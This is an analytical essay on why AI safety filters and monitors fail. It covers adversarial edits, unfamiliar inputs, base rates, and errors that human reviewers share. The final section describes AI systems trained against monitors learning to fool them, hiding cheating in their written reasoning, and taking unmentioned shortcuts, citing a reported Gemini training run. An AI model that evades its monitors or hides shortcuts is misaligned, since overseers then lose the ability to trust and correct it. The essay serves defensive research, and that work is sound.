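Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal this error. MNIST digits are centred and cleaned up, so crude features can predict the label better than they would in general handwriting. For example, a high number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in this dataset, and small changes to the pixels hardly affect that number. A network can rely on such features and do well on both ordinary and adversarial test images.

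Tramèr's team reduced the problem by also shifting and rotating the training digits, which makes some of the crude features less useful. Networks trained this way agreed with people more often, but those trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended network. A better measure of distance would also help, but the team proves that finding one that always matches human judgement is as hard as solving the classification task.

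Most image classifiers are not yet robust enough for the problem to be this severe. In one of the paper's ImageNet examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple moves the image a straight-line distance of 19, while the robust ImageNet networks that Santurkar's team used for generation were trained against changes of up to 3. A filter for small objects, such as a weapon in the corner of a photograph, would have a smaller margin, because adding or removing the object changes the image less. Srinivas and colleagues' regime of excessive robustness is the same problem described in terms of gradients.

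Text seems more exposed, because one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. "You should give aspirin to young children" is dangerous advice, and "You should not give aspirin to young children" is sound. A guard model whose verdict never changes when someone inserts or deletes one word must give both sentences the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them. A series of such changes can turn any text into any other, so a guard with this property for all texts would give them all the same verdict, like Jacobsen's constant classifier.

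Smoothing can cause the same error less obviously. Suppose a guard makes many copies of a text, hides a random 70% of the words in each, and takes a majority vote over the copies. About seven in ten copies of the sound advice then lack the word "not" and can't be distinguished from copies of the dangerous advice. If the guard flags most copies of the dangerous advice, it will probably flag the sound advice too.

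None of these experiments tested text filters, but the way the methods work suggests that developers who train on paraphrases, which keep the label, should also train on tiny edits that reverse it. Tramèr and colleagues mention a language project in which people made such edits by hand.

### Unfamiliar inputs that look probable

A generative classifier can refuse inputs that are too improbable under its model. This safeguard works only if the model assigns low probabilities to unfamiliar inputs. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) found that deep generative models often assign them high probabilities instead.

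The team trained Glow, a flow model that computes exact densities, on CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles. They measured how many bits per colour value the model needs to encode an image, where fewer bits mean a higher density. New CIFAR-10 images needed 3.46 bits on average, but house numbers from SVHN, which were not in its training data, needed only 2.39. Over the 3,072 colour values in an image, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so the model assigned a typical house number a density about 2^3,300 times that of a typical image of the kind it was trained on.

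Two other types of generative model made the same mistake, and averaging five Glow models didn't help. A model trained on house numbers did not make the reverse mistake of assigning higher density to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers. Images of a single colour had the highest density of all.

Nalisnick's team explains this by arguing that images of house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same average colours but less variation. Suppose a model describes 3,072 independent numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The squares of the numbers in a typical sample add up to about 3,072, give or take 78. If unfamiliar inputs have the same mean but a variance of only 0.25, their squares add up to about 768. The log-density falls by half the sum of squares, so it is about 1,152 higher for the unfamiliar inputs. Yet the model would practically never generate one, because there are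 so few possible inputs that close to the centre.

One remedy is to reject inputs whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed such a test in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, and it worked in several of the hard cases. The test can't catch an unfamiliar input whose density is in the normal range.

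Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, use a similar idea but look at the density around each input. A spike in the density that is 1,000 times as high as its surroundings but only a millionth as wide contains very little probability. They argue that spikes like this form around simple images because such images vary in fewer ways. Their method therefore estimates the number of directions in which the model's images can vary near the input, and accepts the input only if both that number and the density are high. It matched or beat other methods that used the same generative models.

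Other researchers attribute these errors to simple visual features. According to *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), the background can dominate an input's density, so the paper's method divides that density by the density from a second model that has learned mainly background. This improved detection for images and genetic sequences. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) instead corrects for how simple each image is, which doesn't require training a second model.

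Researchers still disagree about the cause of these failures. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) notes that some attribute them to errors in the trained models and reject the explanation that high-density regions contain little probability. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticizes most fixes for reducing a whole generative model to one or a few numbers.

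A perfect density might not solve the problem either. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which familiar inputs follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve around 2, both with variance 1. The exact density of the familiar inputs treats −2 and 2 as equally improbable, although an input of 2 is much more likely to be unfamiliar. In a random pair with one input of each kind, the unfamiliar one has the lower density about 86% of the time. With a badly wrong model centred on −1,000, this rises to 92%, because that model's density falls steadily from left to right. Li, Lu and colleagues also found that making a density model of ImageNet features less accurate improved its detection of unfamiliar images. So a detector needs some assumption about what unfamiliar inputs look like.

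For text, a general language model can supply that assumption. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) treated newsgroup posts as familiar and sentences from film reviews as unfamiliar. The probability from Llama-7B was lower for the unfamiliar text only 0.8% of the time, far worse than guessing. Length probably explains much of this, because every extra token lowers a text's probability and the film-review sentences are short.

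The team then divided the probability from the original Llama-7B by the probability from a copy fine-tuned on newsgroup posts. Both models process the same tokens, so the effect of length largely cancels. This ratio separated the two kinds of text almost perfectly. But the method worked poorly on short questions, which contain too little information, so the team had the fine-tuned model write an answer and scored that as well. Many of the prompts that a guard model judges are just as short.

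### When neither label fits

Even a reliable measure of familiarity doesn't help if the filter doesn't use it to make decisions. Suppose a generative guard normally gives a 40-token prompt a log-probability of about −120 under the better-fitting label. A prompt about a new kind of harm then gets −300 under "unsafe" and −290 under "safe". Both labels fit it badly, but the guard's output depends only on the difference of 10, which gives a harm probability of 0.00005. The prompt passes because it resembles harmless text slightly more than it resembles the old harms.

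The second term in LLaDA-Guard's training loss addresses this only for texts like the training data, and the final decision still depends only on the difference between the labels. Lek and colleagues caution that their results don't guarantee robustness to future safety taxonomies, which would include new categories of harm.

Discriminative filters have the same weakness. Li and colleagues point out that a classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of them if the airplane shares the features that separate the two. In their text example, a model judges with 96.3% accuracy whether one sentence follows from another. A confidence threshold set to accept 95% of sentence pairs from the familiar dataset also accepted over 95% of pairs from a second dataset and over 92% from a third. The second dataset's task is much the same, so accepting those pairs may be harmless,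 but the third dataset's task is different.

Adding a third label for "anything else" is only a partial remedy. Li's team trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the third class. It correctly put bottles and cans in that class, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. Similarly, a guard model with an "other harms" label would probably recognize only new harms that resemble the examples its developers thought of.

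Training a filter to be unsure about unrelated inputs can also make it less accurate on inputs it should recognize. In another of the team's tests, a network trained this way on CIFAR-10 became better at spotting most kinds of unfamiliar images, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%.

A generative guard could also compare its scores with a general language model's, using the ratio that Zhang and colleagues used. If the prompt with log-probabilities of −300 and −290 gets −150 from the general model, it is ordinary language that neither label describes. The guard could then send it to a person or a stronger model instead of passing it. LLaDA-Guard's developers could use LLaDA, the general model they started from, for this comparison, but they don't report doing so. The check would also flag many harmless prompts on unusual subjects, and it wouldn't stop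 an attacker who makes an input look typical, as some attacks on image classifiers do by lowering the input's energy.

### Rare harms and balanced training data

A filter can describe both labels perfectly and still be wrong about most of what it flags. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is harmful are the odds before anyone looks at it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, p(x|harmful) / p(x|harmless). Suppose one message in 10,000 is harmful, and a particular message is 50 times as probable among harmful messages as among harmless ones:

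odds of harm = (1 / 9,999) × 50 = 0.005

The message therefore has about a 0.5% chance of being harmful. A filter trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples would output 50 / 51, or 0.98, for the same message.

| Likelihood ratio | Output after balanced training | Actual probability if 1 in 10,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.01% |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 9% |
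| 9,999 | 0.9999 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 0.99999 | 91% |

At a threshold of 0.5, this filter flags every message with a likelihood ratio above 1. To flag only messages that are more likely harmful than not, the operator must raise the threshold to 0.9999. Equivalently, they could keep the threshold at 0.5 and subtract 9.2, the natural logarithm of 9,999, from the filter's log-odds.

Subtracting a constant works only if the ratio is accurate at the extremes. The difference between outputs of 0.98 and 0.9999 barely affects results on a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, but it determines almost all decisions on real traffic. LLaDA-Guard also has random error from hiding different tokens.

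LLaDA-Guard's training data were balanced in this way, and Lek and colleagues note that the real proportion is often unknown. Its good calibration on benchmarks with a lot of harmful text therefore doesn't mean that it would be well calibrated in a deployed chatbot.

Tests on harmless prompts show how hard it is to establish that a filter raises few enough false alarms. One dataset, PHTest, contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 5% of them, LLaDA-Guard 12%, and WildGuard 23%. On another dataset, 339 harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks, LLaDA-Guard made no errors, but a filter with a false-alarm rate of 0.9% would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 339 right. If one message in 10,000 were harmful and a filter caught every one, a false-alarm rate of 0.9% would make about 99% of its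 flags wrong. Prompts in these datasets are harder than everyday ones, so the rate on real traffic should be lower, but only a test on far more harmless messages could show that it is low enough.

An operator can run the filter on real traffic without letting it block anything, as Anthropic did with its classifiers, and then choose the threshold that gives an acceptable number of false alarms. The operator can do this without knowing how common harmful messages are, but still needs labelled examples to measure how many of them the filter misses at that threshold.

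Evidence from a second source also helps. If two filters each give a ratio of 50 and their errors are independent, the combined ratio is 2,500, which raises the chance of harm to 20%. Filters trained on similar data make similar errors, so the real gain would be smaller. The starting odds matter just as much. If one in ten messages from a group of accounts is harmful, a ratio of 50 from one filter means an 85% chance of harm.

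### Errors that people share

Operators often use people as the second source of evidence, and Lek's team recommends human review for high-impact decisions. Human review works best if people and the filter make different mistakes, but a robust image classifier can be used to find image changes that mislead people too.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used image classifiers to compute small changes to photographs and asked people what they saw. Changes computed with robust networks often affected people's answers, while changes of the same size computed with ordinary networks hardly did. With the robust networks, the researchers could also steer people towards a category chosen in advance. This fits the finding that the gradients of robust networks follow features that people recognize.

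Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found a related effect in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They showed people CIFAR-10 images that had been altered to fool their best robust classifier. They estimated from the answers that human accuracy under such attacks would level off near 90%, because some of the altered images no longer match their original labels. A benchmark that counts these images as the classifier's mistakes would penalize it for agreeing with people. The effect is stronger with larger changes. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25 brightness steps reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 images.

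Neither study used a safety filter, but their results are relevant to human review. If a change turns a violent image into one that people see as peaceful, the filter and the reviewer may both be right to pass it. But some harm doesn't depend on what a person sees at a glance. A picture of a real victim, for example, may still be harmful after a change that makes reviewers mistake it for something else. Someone could also alter a harmless picture to look forbidden, and the reviewer would then confirm the filter's false alarm.

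Shared errors reduce the value of a second check. Suppose a filter misses 10% of altered harmful images and reviewers also miss 10%. If the errors are independent, 1% get past both. If half of the images that fool the filter also fool the reviewers, 5% get past both. These figures assume reviewers see the images the filter passed. If they see only flagged images, which costs less, they can correct false alarms but can't catch anything the filter misses.

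Researchers have found realistic pictures that people label consistently but robust classifiers get wrong, so the overlap between human and classifier errors is far from complete. Human review therefore still helps, but an operator should measure how much by testing people on the same altered images that fool the filter. A second filter that judges the text around an image, or the history of an account, may share fewer errors with the first. Review is also harder when harms are rare, because someone who sees 99 false alarms for every real case may come to expect the next flag to be false.

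### Training an AI system against its monitor

Developers can use a monitor to train an AI system as well as to raise alarms, by penalizing the system whenever the monitor rates its behaviour as harmful. The system then learns to get lower harm ratings, which it could do by behaving better, by producing patterns that fool the monitor, or by hiding what it does.

A more robust monitor should be harder to exploit through meaningless patterns. If its gradient follows features that matter, the easiest way to lower its output may be to remove those features. In image generation, robust classifiers guide a diffusion model towards better pictures than ordinary classifiers do. But robustness is guaranteed and tested only for changes up to a certain size, and training has no such limit. Over many updates, a system's outputs can move as far as necessary from those on which the developers tested the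 monitor.

A model can also hide its behaviour from a monitor. Suppose a monitor reads a model's written reasoning and flags any mention of cheating on a test. The model can lower the monitor's output either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. Both remove the same words, so the gradient of the monitor's output doesn't favour one over the other. If the reasoning is identical whether or not the model cheats, even an ideal classifier of that text can't tell the two cases apart.

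In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but this didn't mean that it took fewer. The share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize its models' written reasoning. Google's report does not test a robust classifier, so it can't show whether a monitor with more meaningful gradients would have led the model to hide more shortcuts or fewer.

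Probes could suffer from a similar effect. A linear probe depends on a single weighted sum of the activations. If training lowers that sum from 1.1 to −3, the probe's output falls from 0.75 to 0.05, but thousands of other directions in the activations could still represent the same plan. A generative monitor that models all the activations would be harder to evade this way, because the whole pattern would have to look harmless. This is an inference from the mathematics, and long enough training might still produce such a pattern.

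The simplest precaution is to keep at least one monitor out of training and compare its scores with those of the monitor that supplies the penalty. If the training monitor's scores improve steadily and the other's don't, the system is probably learning to lower the penalty without improving its behavior. Developers can also check results directly, such as by testing a program on cases the model never saw, instead of relying on what the model wrote about it. But if they repeatedly discard training runs that the separate monitor flags, they are selecting for systems that it fails to catch, and its warnings gradually become less informative.
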